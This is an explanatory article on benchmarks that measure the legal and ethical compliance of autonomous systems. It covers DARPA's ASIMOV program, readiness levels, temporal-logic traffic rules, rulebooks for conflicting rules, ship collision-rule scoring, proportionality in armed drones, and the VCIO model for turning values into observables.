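# Benchmarks for the Ethical and Legal Compliance of Autonomous Systems

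## What is a compliance benchmark for autonomous systems?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, uncrewed ships, warehouse robots and armed drones can work this way, as can software agents that book travel or send messages for their owners. A compliance benchmark is a fixed set of test situations and scoring rules that measures how far such a system's behaviour meets stated legal or ethical requirements. Its main users are the people who must decide whether a system is fit for use, and on what terms, before anything has gone wrong.

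In a May 2026 trial, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR* (the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness), flew a simulated drone that searched an area for military targets and reported them. The drone classified vehicles and people well, including bystanders, and completed missions at a high rate. But it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in the easier test situations. Somebody has to decide whether to field that drone. Diller and colleagues would keep it out of areas where bystanders are likely. A count of targets found would not have shown the need for that restriction.

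### Technical, legal and ethical performance

People asking whether a drone is good can easily confuse its technical performance, legal compliance and ethical performance. Technical performance is how well it does its task, for example whether its camera software can pick out a radar truck in the rain. Legal compliance is whether its conduct stays within the rules that bind its users. In armed conflict, those rules come mainly from international humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and take precautions. Ethical performance is how well its conduct respects the values of its users and the public, whether or not the law requires it.

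The trial shows how these differ. The camera software recognised the bystanders, so poor vision does not explain the failure. The drone may not have broken the law either, because marking a target is not yet an attack, and the law does not forbid every attack near civilians. The drone lacked a restraint that its operators wanted. Conversely, a drone that held back near every bystander could still break the law by attacking an empty hospital building that it had mistaken for a barracks, if its operators had skipped the precautions that would have caught the mistake.

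That last case also shows why the separation is never complete, since a machine that misidentifies what it sees cannot reliably follow any rule about it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, issued the call for proposals *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) to find a way to evaluate a weapon's ethical decisions independently of its technical performance. Yet its list of observables, the things that a test can record directly, starts with object detection and target identification. Collateral damage, proportional force and whether the machine had another choice appear further down. Diller and colleagues built a partial remedy into their framework, an option to feed the drone's decision software perfect detections straight from the simulator, so that any remaining errors are errors of reasoning.

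The word "autonomous" is also hard to define, at least for weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that the most cited definition, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (updated in 2023), covers any system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It adds that there is no agreed test for whether a given weapon is fully autonomous, and that most scholars treat autonomy as a spectrum. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, which falls in the middle of that spectrum because a person picks the target and the drone can then complete the attack alone. For a benchmark, the label matters less than which decisions the machine makes by itself. A test of the Bumblebee could leave out the choice of target and still examine the last stretch of flight, when a bystander may walk into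 view.

### Readiness levels

Some teams report the outcome of such tests as a readiness level, a grade for how fit a technology is for use. These grades are based on NASA's scale of technology readiness levels, which dates from the 1970s and has nine steps. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles, at level 7 a prototype works in the setting where people will use it, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in operation. Manufacturing readiness levels, which followed in the 1990s, grade how ready a technology is for production. Both scales give engineers, buyers and managers a common way to describe a project's progress.

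The shorthand works less well for software that learns from data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike those it trained on. A target recogniser that works very well in clear weather may do poorly in fog, and one trained on desert terrain may do poorly in jungle. Mechanical systems mostly fail in repeatable ways, but these failures depend on context and are hard for testers to foresee.

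Browne and Bailey would therefore make a military AI system pass five gates on its way to deployment:

- alignment: its behaviour fits the commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement;
- justified confidence: test evidence supports the trust that people place in it;
- governance: an organisation oversees it throughout its life and has a fallback if it misbehaves;
- data readiness: the data for training and testing suit the mission;
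- human readiness: the operators understand what it can and cannot do.

These gates are qualitative, and Browne and Bailey concede that what counts as "aligned" enough is partly a value judgement. Anyone who scores compliance numerically also has to make that judgement, usually when setting the pass mark.

Other scales have multiplied since machine learning spread. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) surveys many of them, including a ten-level scale on which a project can move back down and an eleven-level one that puts data audits and compliance before any technical work. It also reports that when Browne and co-workers applied minimum thresholds on the five gates to real cases, commercial products at level 9 on NASA's scale came out as low as level 1. The paper's own nine-level scale caps a system at the level of its weakest dimension, so strong experimental results cannot raise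 the level of a project whose right to use its data is in doubt.

These levels mean little without stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which engineers designed and tested the system. Vasquez and colleagues take this point from work for the European Commission, which found that narrow applications reach high readiness while general ones lag behind. Suppose a company has flown a drone successfully over open desert by day. The drone may deserve a 7 for finding radar trucks in those conditions, but it deserves less for finding military vehicles anywhere, because the evidence does not cover that broader claim. Under Vasquez and colleagues' rule, it would get the lower grade. A commander who sees only a "7" on a data sheet cannot tell which of the two claims the company tested. For legal and ethical behaviour, the conditions must also include how many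 civilians are present and how close they are.

An Autonomy Readiness Level (ARL) applies the idea to ethical and legal behaviour. DARPA proposed ARLs in its call as a counterpart to the older scales, and imagined results such as "Equitable ARL8", with a separate level for each principle. It left the number of levels and their definitions to the contractors. Diller and colleagues base their ARL on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. ARLs from different teams are therefore not comparable, and they have little to do with the similarly named "AI Readiness Level" of Browne's group or of Vasquez's.

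### The DARPA ASIMOV program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened the ASIMOV program on 25 January 2024. The name honours Isaac Asimov, whose stories explored how his Three Laws of Robotics break down. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV Benchmark, which tests whether models that control robots recognise dangerous or undesirable actions, is unrelated. Under the program, DARPA is funding only benchmarks, not the development of weapons or control software. According to The New Republic, DARPA set aside $5 million for ASIMOV in its 2024 budget request, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

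DARPA's stated hypothesis is really a recommendation that the military should have a workable framework for measuring autonomy as it scales up autonomous systems. Later in the call, DARPA makes a falsifiable claim based on the work of manufacturing experts, who had divided readiness into separate strands and graded each one. It contended that the same method could quantify how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a system performs in it. The agency also argued that common standards often come before wide adoption, as with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and expected the same of autonomy in both military and civilian use.

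The program bases its ethical content on five AI principles that the US Department of Defense had already adopted. Diller and colleagues restate them in terms that would fit any organisation, and DARPA gave an example of how each might be put into practice.

| Principle | Requirement, as restated by Diller and colleagues | DARPA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Operators and systems took due care for the situation |
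| Equitable | Organisations take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Developers took such steps in development, testing and deployment |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | Developers used transparent, auditable methods, data and documentation |
| Reliable | Systems have explicit, well-defined uses, and undergo testing for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their life | Engineers built in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |
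| Governable | Systems fulfil their intended function, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or shut down if they misbehave | Engineers built in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences |

Much of this concerns people and paperwork. A simulator can record whether a drone held back near a bystander, but not whether its developers documented their data sources. The boundaries between the principles are also unclear. DARPA puts the off-switch under "reliable", but in the restated wording it belongs under "governable". Teams that score each principle separately have to settle such questions themselves, and may settle them differently.

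DARPA also narrowed "ethical" to "military operational values", which it defined as the principles and standards that guide military personnel in operations. It wanted the benchmarks to reflect doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A critic could fairly object that a system might score well by this standard mainly for doing what its commander wants. DARPA planned one counterweight, an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications that would contribute views from outside the military's own values.

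The program covers only autonomous weapons. DARPA considered lethal ones the hardest case such a benchmark could face. It argued that self-driving cars and language models had plenty of training data and fairly controlled surroundings, whereas a weapon must act on scarce information against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. This is a reasonable argument that weapons are the harder case, but a less convincing reason to expect the results to transfer to other systems. Traffic law and the law of war impose different requirements, and a drone that handles bystanders properly may be unable to determine who has right of way at a junction.

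DARPA borrowed three terms from systems engineering and explained them through the US electrical code. The "reference" is the part of the rulebook that applies to a class of situations, such as the sections of the code on wiring a factory. An "instance" is a specific use case that testers measure against the reference, and an "approach" is one way of handling that use case. For the search drone, the reference would be the benchmark for autonomous weapons, the instance would be a search for a radar truck near a village, and the approach would be the drone's software. Testers use the reference first to rate how hard the village search is and then to grade the software's handling of it. They can compare rival software by running it through the same search. DARPA wanted to examine intermediate steps of reasoning as well as final decisions, so it required "white box" programs, whose workings are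 open to inspection, for the initial tests.

DARPA planned two 12-month phases. In the first, contractors would break the five principles down into testable parts and build a simulator that generates scenes for cameras, laser sensors and radar, while a government team checked how many situations each benchmark covered and how steady its scores were. DARPA would then choose among the results and could drop contractors or cut their share of the work. The optional second phase would add harder situations, such as perfidy (feigning protected status in order to attack), use real sensor data to calibrate the simulator, and try to get nearly the same coverage from fewer measurements. DARPA did not plan to create a formal standard, but hoped that later programs could.

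On 19 December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Saab teamed up with MIT, and the University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, told ASU News that earlier international debate had stayed general, while his team wanted to judge particular systems (*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*). In DARPA's announcement, the program manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

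### The program's status in October 2026

If the contracts began around the time of that announcement, the second phase would now be nearly over. DARPA does not appear to have announced whether a second phase took place, which contractors it kept, or what the program as a whole has found. DARPA's undated web page for the program, *ASIMOV*, covers only the program's aims. HigherGov's summary of the agency's fiscal 2026 budget request, *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, includes work on ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems but does not name the program or give an amount for it.

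Public sources point to work by two of the seven contractors. In April 2026, CoVar (2026) mentioned GEARS, software it had developed under ASIMOV that lets users design scenarios and examine the dilemmas in them. (The "Phase II" award in the same press release belongs to a different DARPA effort.) REBAR very probably came out of the program too. Diller and colleagues acknowledge DARPA's funding without naming the program, but several of them work at Kitware and others at Duality Robotics. Duality AI (2025), whose Falcon simulator they used, announced in May 2025 that it was working with both the Kitware and CoVar teams on ASIMOV. However, REBAR is one team's benchmark and does not replace the government's own evaluation of all seven.

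The policy behind the program has started to change. DARPA included Directive 3000.09 in its plans, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon memo of January 2026 appears to have removed that requirement, according to *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons. By July, the Defense Department was revising its policies on lethal AI-powered weapons under an order from President Trump, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. Contractors who wrote their tests to the 2023 directive may have to rewrite some of them.

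## How can a legal rule be turned into a number?

The German Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely if it brakes suddenly, but it gives no distance in metres. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues attribute such vagueness to courts' need to decide cases even when evidence is missing. An autonomous car records its surroundings as it drives, so engineers can state the rule exactly and check it at each moment.

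### From statute to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, turned German motorway rules into formulas in four steps. They first collected the sources for each rule: the statute, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Next they restated the rule in full in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it before the team wrote any formulas. The restated safe-gap rule, for example, gives a driver a set time to restore the gap if another car cuts in and leaves it too short. The team used 3 seconds in its tests.

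In the third step, they defined each term by something measurable, which involved much of the legal judgement. A car is in "congestion" if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are doing 10 km/h or less. A driver may pass a slow queue on the right at a "slightly higher speed", which means less than 20 km/h faster. Braking on an empty road is "abrupt" if the deceleration exceeds 2 m/s². The team lists these values as user-defined, and another team could reasonably pick others.

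Finally they wrote the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. In words, the safe-gap formula runs:

> At all times, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last 3 seconds, the gap to it is larger than the safe gap.

The safe gap is the difference between two stopping distances:

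safe gap = vt + v²/2a − u²/2b

Here v is the speed of the car behind, t its reaction time and a its hardest braking, while u and b are the speed and hardest braking of the car in front.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) follows one at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car's reaction time is 1 second, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes fully, it stops after 625/16, or about 39.1 m. The rear car covers 30 m before it starts braking and another 900/16, or about 56.3 m, while slowing down. It needs a gap of 30 + (900 − 625)/16, or about 47.2 m. If the recording shows a gap of 40 m, the car scores 40 − 47.2 = −7.2 m. At a gap of 60 m, it would score +12.8 m. Engineers call this margin robustness. It is positive when the recorded behaviour satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks the rule.

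Whether the score is positive or negative depends on assumptions that the statute does not specify. In their tests, Maierhofer and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds and assumed that the car behind could brake at 10 m/s² and the one in front at 10.5 m/s². With those values, the safe gap shrinks to about 24.2 m, and the same 40 m gap passes with 15.8 m to spare. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit a computer, but a person's is closer to 1 second. Anyone who builds a benchmark on the shorter time has in effect decided that a driverless car may legally follow more closely than a human driver may. A lawyer should review that decision before anyone relies on the score.

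Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on the recorded paths of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. They scored each rule as pass or fail and did not compute margins. About 63% of vehicles kept the safe gap, 78% kept to the speed limits, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. A benchmark that demanded full compliance would therefore fail most ordinary drivers. Either motorists often break the law, which is plausible, or the formulas are stricter than a court would be.

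Some of the perfect scores arose only because the rule never applied. Every vehicle obeyed the rule on leaving a lane open for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam, for example, because the recordings contained no jams. A formula of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false. A benchmark should therefore also report how often each rule applied. Otherwise, a car could earn a high score by driving where few of the rules apply.

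*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, later extended the approach from motorways to junctions with lights, with signs and with neither. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same safe-gap equation to a car whose manoeuvres a language model proposes. It checks those manoeuvres against the formal rules instead of putting the rules in the model's prompt, because the model might misread them.

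### What the combined score leaves out

To get one number from a formula with several parts, the usual method takes the smaller margin when two conditions must both hold, the larger when either is enough, and the smallest over the whole recording when a condition must always hold. Each step loses information because it keeps only one margin.

The car in the example can get a much better score than −7.2 m this way. The safe-gap rule applies only if the two cars share a lane, and "if A, then B" is logically the same as "not A, or B". If the front car would have to move 1.5 m sideways to leave the lane, the margin for "not in the same lane" is −1.5 m. The margin for the gap is −7.2 m, and the method takes the larger of the two, −1.5 m. Serious tailgating then scores as a minor violation, because the rule would not have applied after a small sideways move. To get −7.2 m, engineers have to treat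 the conditions as yes-or-no questions and measure only the gap.

Units cause more trouble when several rules apply. If the speed limit is 25 m/s, the car is also speeding by 5 m/s. In metres and metres per second, the gap is the worse breach, at −7.2 against −5, but if speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the speeding becomes −18 and is the worse breach. An engineer can remove the units by dividing each breach by its limit, which gives −0.15 for the gap and −0.20 for the speed. But this ranks driving 20% over the limit as worse than leaving a gap 15% too short, a ranking with no basis in the traffic code.

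*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) uses a different common scale, basing the margin for each term on the predicted probability that the term will hold in the near future. Probabilities have no units, so they are easier to compare. However, the score then depends on a prediction model, and according to the paper, an inaccurate margin for one term spreads through the whole formula.

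The method also ignores how long a breach lasts, because it keeps only the worst moment. A car that drops to 40 m for half a second and a car that stays at 40 m for ten minutes both score −7.2 m. Adding up the shortfall over time separates them, with 3.6 metre-seconds for the first car and about 4,300 for the second. However, a car that was 1 m short for 72 minutes would get roughly the same total as the second car, although it was never in much danger. A benchmark that reports both the depth and the duration of a breach avoids this problem, but it no longer gives a single number.

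Good margins can also hide bad ones if a scorer averages them. A car that stays 100 m back all day builds up a surplus that could offset one dangerous moment. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by capping every margin at zero. A gap of 60 m then scores the same as one of 48 m, and only breaches count. The cap also leaves a car free to pursue its own goals once it is within the law. Without the cap, a car that tried to maximise its margin would drive slowly, far behind everyone else.

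### When rules conflict

Sometimes a driver cannot obey every rule, or can do so only at an absurd cost. Say a van has broken down on a two-way street and blocks the lane. The centre line is solid, and the van's driver is standing beside it. An autonomous car can wait, cross the line, or squeeze through on its own side. With invented figures, its choices look like this:

| Option | Too close to the person by | Over the solid line by | Delay |
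|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 m | 600 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 1.2 m | 5 s |
| Squeeze through | 0.5 m | 0 m | 5 s |

The simplest way to choose is by a weighted sum. Suppose the car gets 100 penalty points per metre too close to the person, 10 per metre over the line and 0.1 per second of delay. Waiting scores 60 points, squeezing past the person 50.5 and crossing the line 12.5, so the car crosses the line, as most human drivers would. If an engineer then raises the penalty for crossing to 50 points per metre to make the car more law-abiding, crossing scores 60.5. Squeezing past the person now has the lowest total, so the change makes the car more dangerous.

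*Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (Clarence Oxford, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist at Iowa State University. She argues that changing the weights does not help, because a weighted sum still allows safety to be traded for other goals.

Many designers therefore divide rules into hard constraints, which the car must never break, and soft ones, which it satisfies as well as it can. If keeping clear of people and staying behind the line are both hard constraints, the car waits, however long that takes. The method fails completely when every option breaks a hard constraint. In Oxford's example, a pedestrian steps out and the car can either brake and risk hitting them or swerve and risk hitting oncoming traffic. The planning software can only report that the problem has no solution, which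 leaves the car without a plan and a scorer with no way to tell which choice was worse.

Rulebooks replace the weights with a ranking. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed them further in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. One rule can rank above another or equal to it, or the two can be incomparable, in which case the rulebook doesn't specify which matters more. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the older methods are special cases of rulebooks. A weighted sum is a rulebook in which all rules rank equally, and a strict list of priorities is a rulebook in which no two rules rank equally.

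*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) counts plan X as at least as good as plan Y if, for every rule that X breaks more badly than Y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that X breaks less badly. In the street with the van, suppose the person's safety ranks highest and the line and the delay are left incomparable. Crossing the line beats squeezing through because it does worse on the line but better on the person's safety, which ranks higher. Waiting and crossing are both acceptable, and neither beats the other. To choose between them, whoever writes the rulebook has to rank delay against road markings, but squeezing through loses under either ranking because the person's safety still ranks above both.

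*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tests a planner on 150 driving scenarios with five ranked rules. In order of priority, they are to avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, keep to the speed limit, arrive on time and keep in lane. Under this ranking, a car may leave its lane to arrive on time, even across a solid line between two lanes going the same way, but it must wait behind a van if passing would take it into the oncoming carriageway.

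But rankings ignore amounts. If avoiding delay ranks above the solid line, the car will cross the line whether that saves ten minutes or one second behind a cyclist. If the line ranks higher, the car will never cross it to avoid a delay, however long. A human driver, and probably a court, would consider how long the wait was and how far ahead the road was clear. Engineers can write such conditions into the rule, for example by ignoring any delay under a minute, but this brings back the hand-picked numbers that the ranking was meant to avoid. Wongpiromsarn says that rulebooks let robots "behave more like people", who attend to the most important rules first. This is true of the big priorities, but people also constantly make small trade-offs.

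Someone also has to choose the ranking. Censi and colleagues simulated a car that could not avoid a collision and gave it different rulebooks. The car took one path when the rulebook ranked at-fault crashes the same as crashes caused by someone else, and another path when at-fault crashes ranked as worse. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits would like the second rulebook, but the people in the other car might not. Oxford describes an arrangement in which regulators fix the top of the ranking and companies add their own rules underneath. This prevents companies from overriding the law, but it leaves the hardest choices to regulators, who may not want to make them.

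A rulebook ranks plans from better to worse, but a benchmark also needs a score. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) comes close to providing one by numbering the priority levels and giving every rule a violation score. It compares plans by the most important rule each one breaks, then by how badly they break it, and then moves down the levels. A tester could report the same two facts for each run, such as "worst breach at level 3, by 1.2 m". This is less tidy than a percentage, but it lets a regulator see at once what went wrong.

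### "Early" and "substantial" action at sea

Ships follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs). According to Lercher and colleagues, a new international safety code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to comply with them. The drafters wrote the regulations in the 1970s for experienced sailors. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules contain no specific quantities for judging whether a ship complied. For example, when two ships risk colliding, one usually has to give way and the other has to "stand on" (hold its course and speed). The ship that gives way must take early and substantial action and keep well clear, but the rules give no figures for "early", "substantial" or "well clear".

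Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, wanted something like a driving test for autonomous vessels, with a score from 0 to 100% for each rule. Several research teams had claimed that their ships complied with the collision regulations without saying which rules they meant or to what degree. Woerner and colleagues based their numbers on admiralty court cases and practice at sea.

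The formula measures "early" by distance. A ship loses marks in proportion to how much of the initial detection distance has closed before it turns. If it detects another vessel at 2,000 m and turns at 1,500 m, it receives a quarter of the maximum deduction for delay. The formula is easy to apply but somewhat harsh, since a ship loses marks even for waiting briefly to see what the other vessel is doing.

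"Substantial" means, by default, a turn of at least 30° or a cut in speed of at least 50%. The turn needs to be big so that the other crew can see it, by eye or on radar, without radio contact. When two ships meet head-on, a ship that turns only 15° loses 25% of the score. The 30° figure comes from common practice, but Woerner and colleagues cite case law that puts the minimum at 35°, so a ship that turns 32° could get full marks on the test and still face criticism in court.

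For the ship that gives way, their published pseudocode adds a tolerance: it drops the deduction if either the turn or the slowdown comes near enough to the target. Read literally, with the default settings, it deducts nothing for the size of the turn when a ship keeps its speed and turns 13°, but leaves a ship that turns 11° with only about a third of its score. A sailor would see little difference between the two turns. The pseudocode may contain a mistake, since one branch can never run, and the team calls its algorithms notional. But a certifying agency that adopted them as printed would pass or fail ships on a 12° threshold that nobody chose.

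The stand-on ship loses marks for changing course, with deductions starting at 2° and reaching the maximum at 30°. But if the other ship fails to act and a collision looms, the stand-on ship must manoeuvre, and courts have often put part of the blame on ships that held their course to the end. The deductions stop once the ship must manoeuvre, and the evaluator has to decide when that is.

Woerner and colleagues also score safety separately from compliance, based on how close the ships come to each other. A ship gets 100% at or beyond a preferred distance and 0% at a distance that counts as a collision, with steps in between for an acceptable pass and a near miss. The evaluator can also adjust for angle, since crossing just ahead of another ship's bow is more dangerous than passing behind its stern at the same distance. Separate scores make sense because a ship can follow every rule and still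 pass too close. However, all these distances are adjustable, so two agencies could give the same voyage very different scores without either making a mistake.

Other work tries to keep some of the vagueness by using fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with degrees. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes software that takes in distance, speed and manoeuvrability and gives advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". This removes the abrupt change between 11° and 13°, although somebody still has to decide where "slightly" shades into "strongly".

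A bigger gap is that the regulations only deal with ships in pairs. Lercher and colleagues give the example of a vessel that must hold its course because a faster ship is overtaking it, but must also turn because a third is crossing its path. The regulations put avoiding a collision above both duties but do not rank the duties against each other. Lercher and colleagues therefore use the same kind of partial ranking as a rulebook, with collisions at the top and, below them, the duties to give way and to stand on, which are incomparable. They measure each duty towards each other ship using temporal-logic margins capped at zero. For collisions, they measure the ships' relative speed when they come too close.

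This lets them count breaches and also check whether each one was forced. A breach is forced if every available route that would have reduced it would also have worsened the ship's compliance with another rule, one that either ranks above the broken rule or has no legal ranking against it. In seven simulated encounters with up to four ships, no ships collided and every breach was forced. In one encounter, three ships approached each other in a triangle, each required to give way to one neighbour and to stand on (keep its course and speed) for the other. All three turned to starboard, which broke their duty to stand on.

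That clean record follows largely from how the team picked the routes. It accepted only combinations in which no ship could do better under the ranked rules by changing its own route, and any breach that remains in such a combination is forced or unavoidable by definition. A more informative trial included a ship that ignored the rules and headed straight for its destination. The audit caught it in three cases out of four, and in the fourth the ship had broken no rule because its duty was to hold its course. All of these tests were simulations in which ships chose their whole route in advance from a limited set, whereas real crews change their plans along the way.

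The work also shows that the written law can allow many different routes. In one three-ship encounter that included a fishing boat, the regulations as they stand allowed 92 combinations of routes. Ranking the duties towards fishing boats above those towards ordinary ships reduced this to 50. A benchmark that accepted only one manoeuvre as correct would fail many ships that had acted legally.

### Distinction and proportionality

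Some rules in the law of armed conflict are hard to fit to this method, but the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants fits fairly well, at least in a simulator, whose designers know what every object is. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes such a test. DARPA funded some of the work, and two of the paper's authors are at Lockheed Martin, one of the ASIMOV contractors. In the test scenario, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital just to the west, an apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south.

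The rule translates easily into "at all times, if the drone attacks something, that thing is a lawful target." The simulator records what the drone took each object to be and what it fired at, and testers can compare both with the truth over many variations of the scene. The result is a count of errors, because robustness makes little sense when the difference between a civilian and a soldier can't be measured in metres. The drone's own certainty would be a poor margin, since a drone that was 99% sure an ambulance was a troop carrier would score very well.

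Some of the "known facts" are decisions made by whoever wrote the scene. The law also protects fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. A soldier who has dropped his rifle but is still running may or may not have surrendered, and the scene's author decides which answer the simulator treats as correct. A good score on distinction therefore means that the drone's choices matched the author's, which is much weaker evidence of legal compliance in doubtful cases than in clear ones.

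Proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, is harder, and even stating the rule takes care. Arkin and colleagues summarise it as avoiding more force than the objective requires, which is a different test. One small, precise missile might be the least force that could stop the convoy, but firing it could still be unlawful if the blast would reach a crowded hospital ward and destroy only two trucks. A benchmark based on the looser wording would pass that attack.

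The safe-gap formula works because the quantities it subtracts are both in metres. A formula for proportionality would have to subtract civilian deaths and injuries from military advantage, which has no unit and no agreed equivalent in deaths or injuries. The military advantage of stopping a convoy also depends on where it is going and what else is happening in the war.

Even so, some useful tests need no exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. If two attacks would bring the same advantage, a drone that chooses the one endangering more civilians is wrong on any view. So is a drone that holds fire when the hospital is empty and attacks when it is full, with everything else the same. These tests treat harm and advantage as incomparable, as a rulebook can, and the drone loses marks only when its choice is worse on one and no better on the other. Testers could also include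 extreme cases on which military lawyers agree. Supporters of scoring can add that commanders weigh harm against advantage anyway, often in a hurry, and that a written test at least makes the assumptions visible.

The objection to going further is that someone would have to decide in advance how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, for scenes they have never seen. A proportionality score of 0.82 would include that person's view of how many bystanders a radar truck is worth, and the commander reading the score would not know this. The outcome in the simulator is also the wrong thing to measure, because legality depends on what the attacker expected at the time. A drone that fires beside a crowded hospital and happens to hit nobody has still done badly, so the test would have to examine the information the drone had when it fired.

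A numerical limit could also become an allowance. If margins were capped at zero, as they are for ships, a drone with a limit of three civilian deaths would score the same for causing two as for causing none. That would be hard to reconcile with the separate duty to take precautions. Arkin and colleagues go beyond the legal minimum with a principle called double intention, under which an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian harm and accept some disadvantage to do so. A score that reflected either the duty or the principle would have to leave the margin for civilian harm uncapped.

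The objections rule out a general proportionality score, but they do not apply to the comparisons or the extreme cases. A benchmark can include those and leave the scenes in between unscored for people to judge. Arkin and colleagues' method relies on a person at a similar point, where a military lawyer defines the minimum that counts as legal.

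## Can ethical principles be measured?

A traffic law specifies what drivers must do, even if it leaves out the exact distance in metres. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" is harder to score because it doesn't specify who has to do what. Most teams that try break the principle down into narrower requirements until they reach something a tester can record. At every step, they have to make choices that the principle leaves open.

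### From a value to an observable

One version of the method comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE, a German engineering association, led the group together with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. The group counted well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines. Nearly all of them named similar values, such as privacy and transparency, but it was unclear how organisations should put these into practice. The group's answer was the VCIO model, which takes its name from its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Here is how it breaks down transparency:

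| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Names a general ethical concern | Transparency |
| Criterion | Defines what fulfils or violates the value | Developers disclose the origin of their data sets |
| Indicator | Asks for a sign that the system meets the criterion | Is there documentation of where the data came from? |
| Observable | Gives a graded answer that an assessor can check | Best: full logs of all training and operating data, with version control. Middle: logs kept by an intermediary, such as the data supplier. Worst: no logs |

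This is only one branch of the group's example, which gives transparency three criteria and twelve indicators. The group describes even that example as work in progress, too rough to apply directly.

The group stresses that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. People who agree that transparency matters may still disagree about whether it requires detailed data logs or explanations that an ordinary person can follow. The group gives the example of a lake used for both drinking water and fishing. Everyone who uses it wants good water quality, but a lower phosphate level is better for drinking and worse for the fish. Even if a laboratory measures the phosphate precisely, the two sides will still disagree about whether a lower level is an improvement.

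The choice of a drone's altitude also brings values into conflict. Flying lower gives the camera a better view of bystanders, which helps the drone avoid harming them, but it intrudes more on the privacy of everyone below. Low flight would therefore score well on precaution and poorly on privacy. The AI Ethics Impact Group accepts that measurement cannot resolve such conflicts. A regulator or user has to rank the values for the case at hand, much as someone writing a rulebook ranks traffic rules.

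The list of values is also open to revision. The group proposed six for its rating: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a specification that builds on the model, omits environmental sustainability and replaces justice with fairness.

### REBAR's 135 observables

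Diller and colleagues adapted the model for machines that testers can run in a simulator. They start from the five principles of the US Department of Defense and break each into key attributes, then behaviours, then observables. For example, one key attribute is object detection. One of its behaviours is detecting the objects that matter for the task, and an observable for that behaviour is whether the drone detected a specific vehicle.

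Even "detected" needs a definition. In one of the team's examples, the drone passes if its camera software recognises the vehicle, with a certainty of 0.35 or higher, in at least half of the frames that show it. That threshold may be enough for a parked truck but far too low for a child who runs behind a wall. Both numbers are adjustable, so a tester who wants to know how carefully the drone looks for people has to check them.

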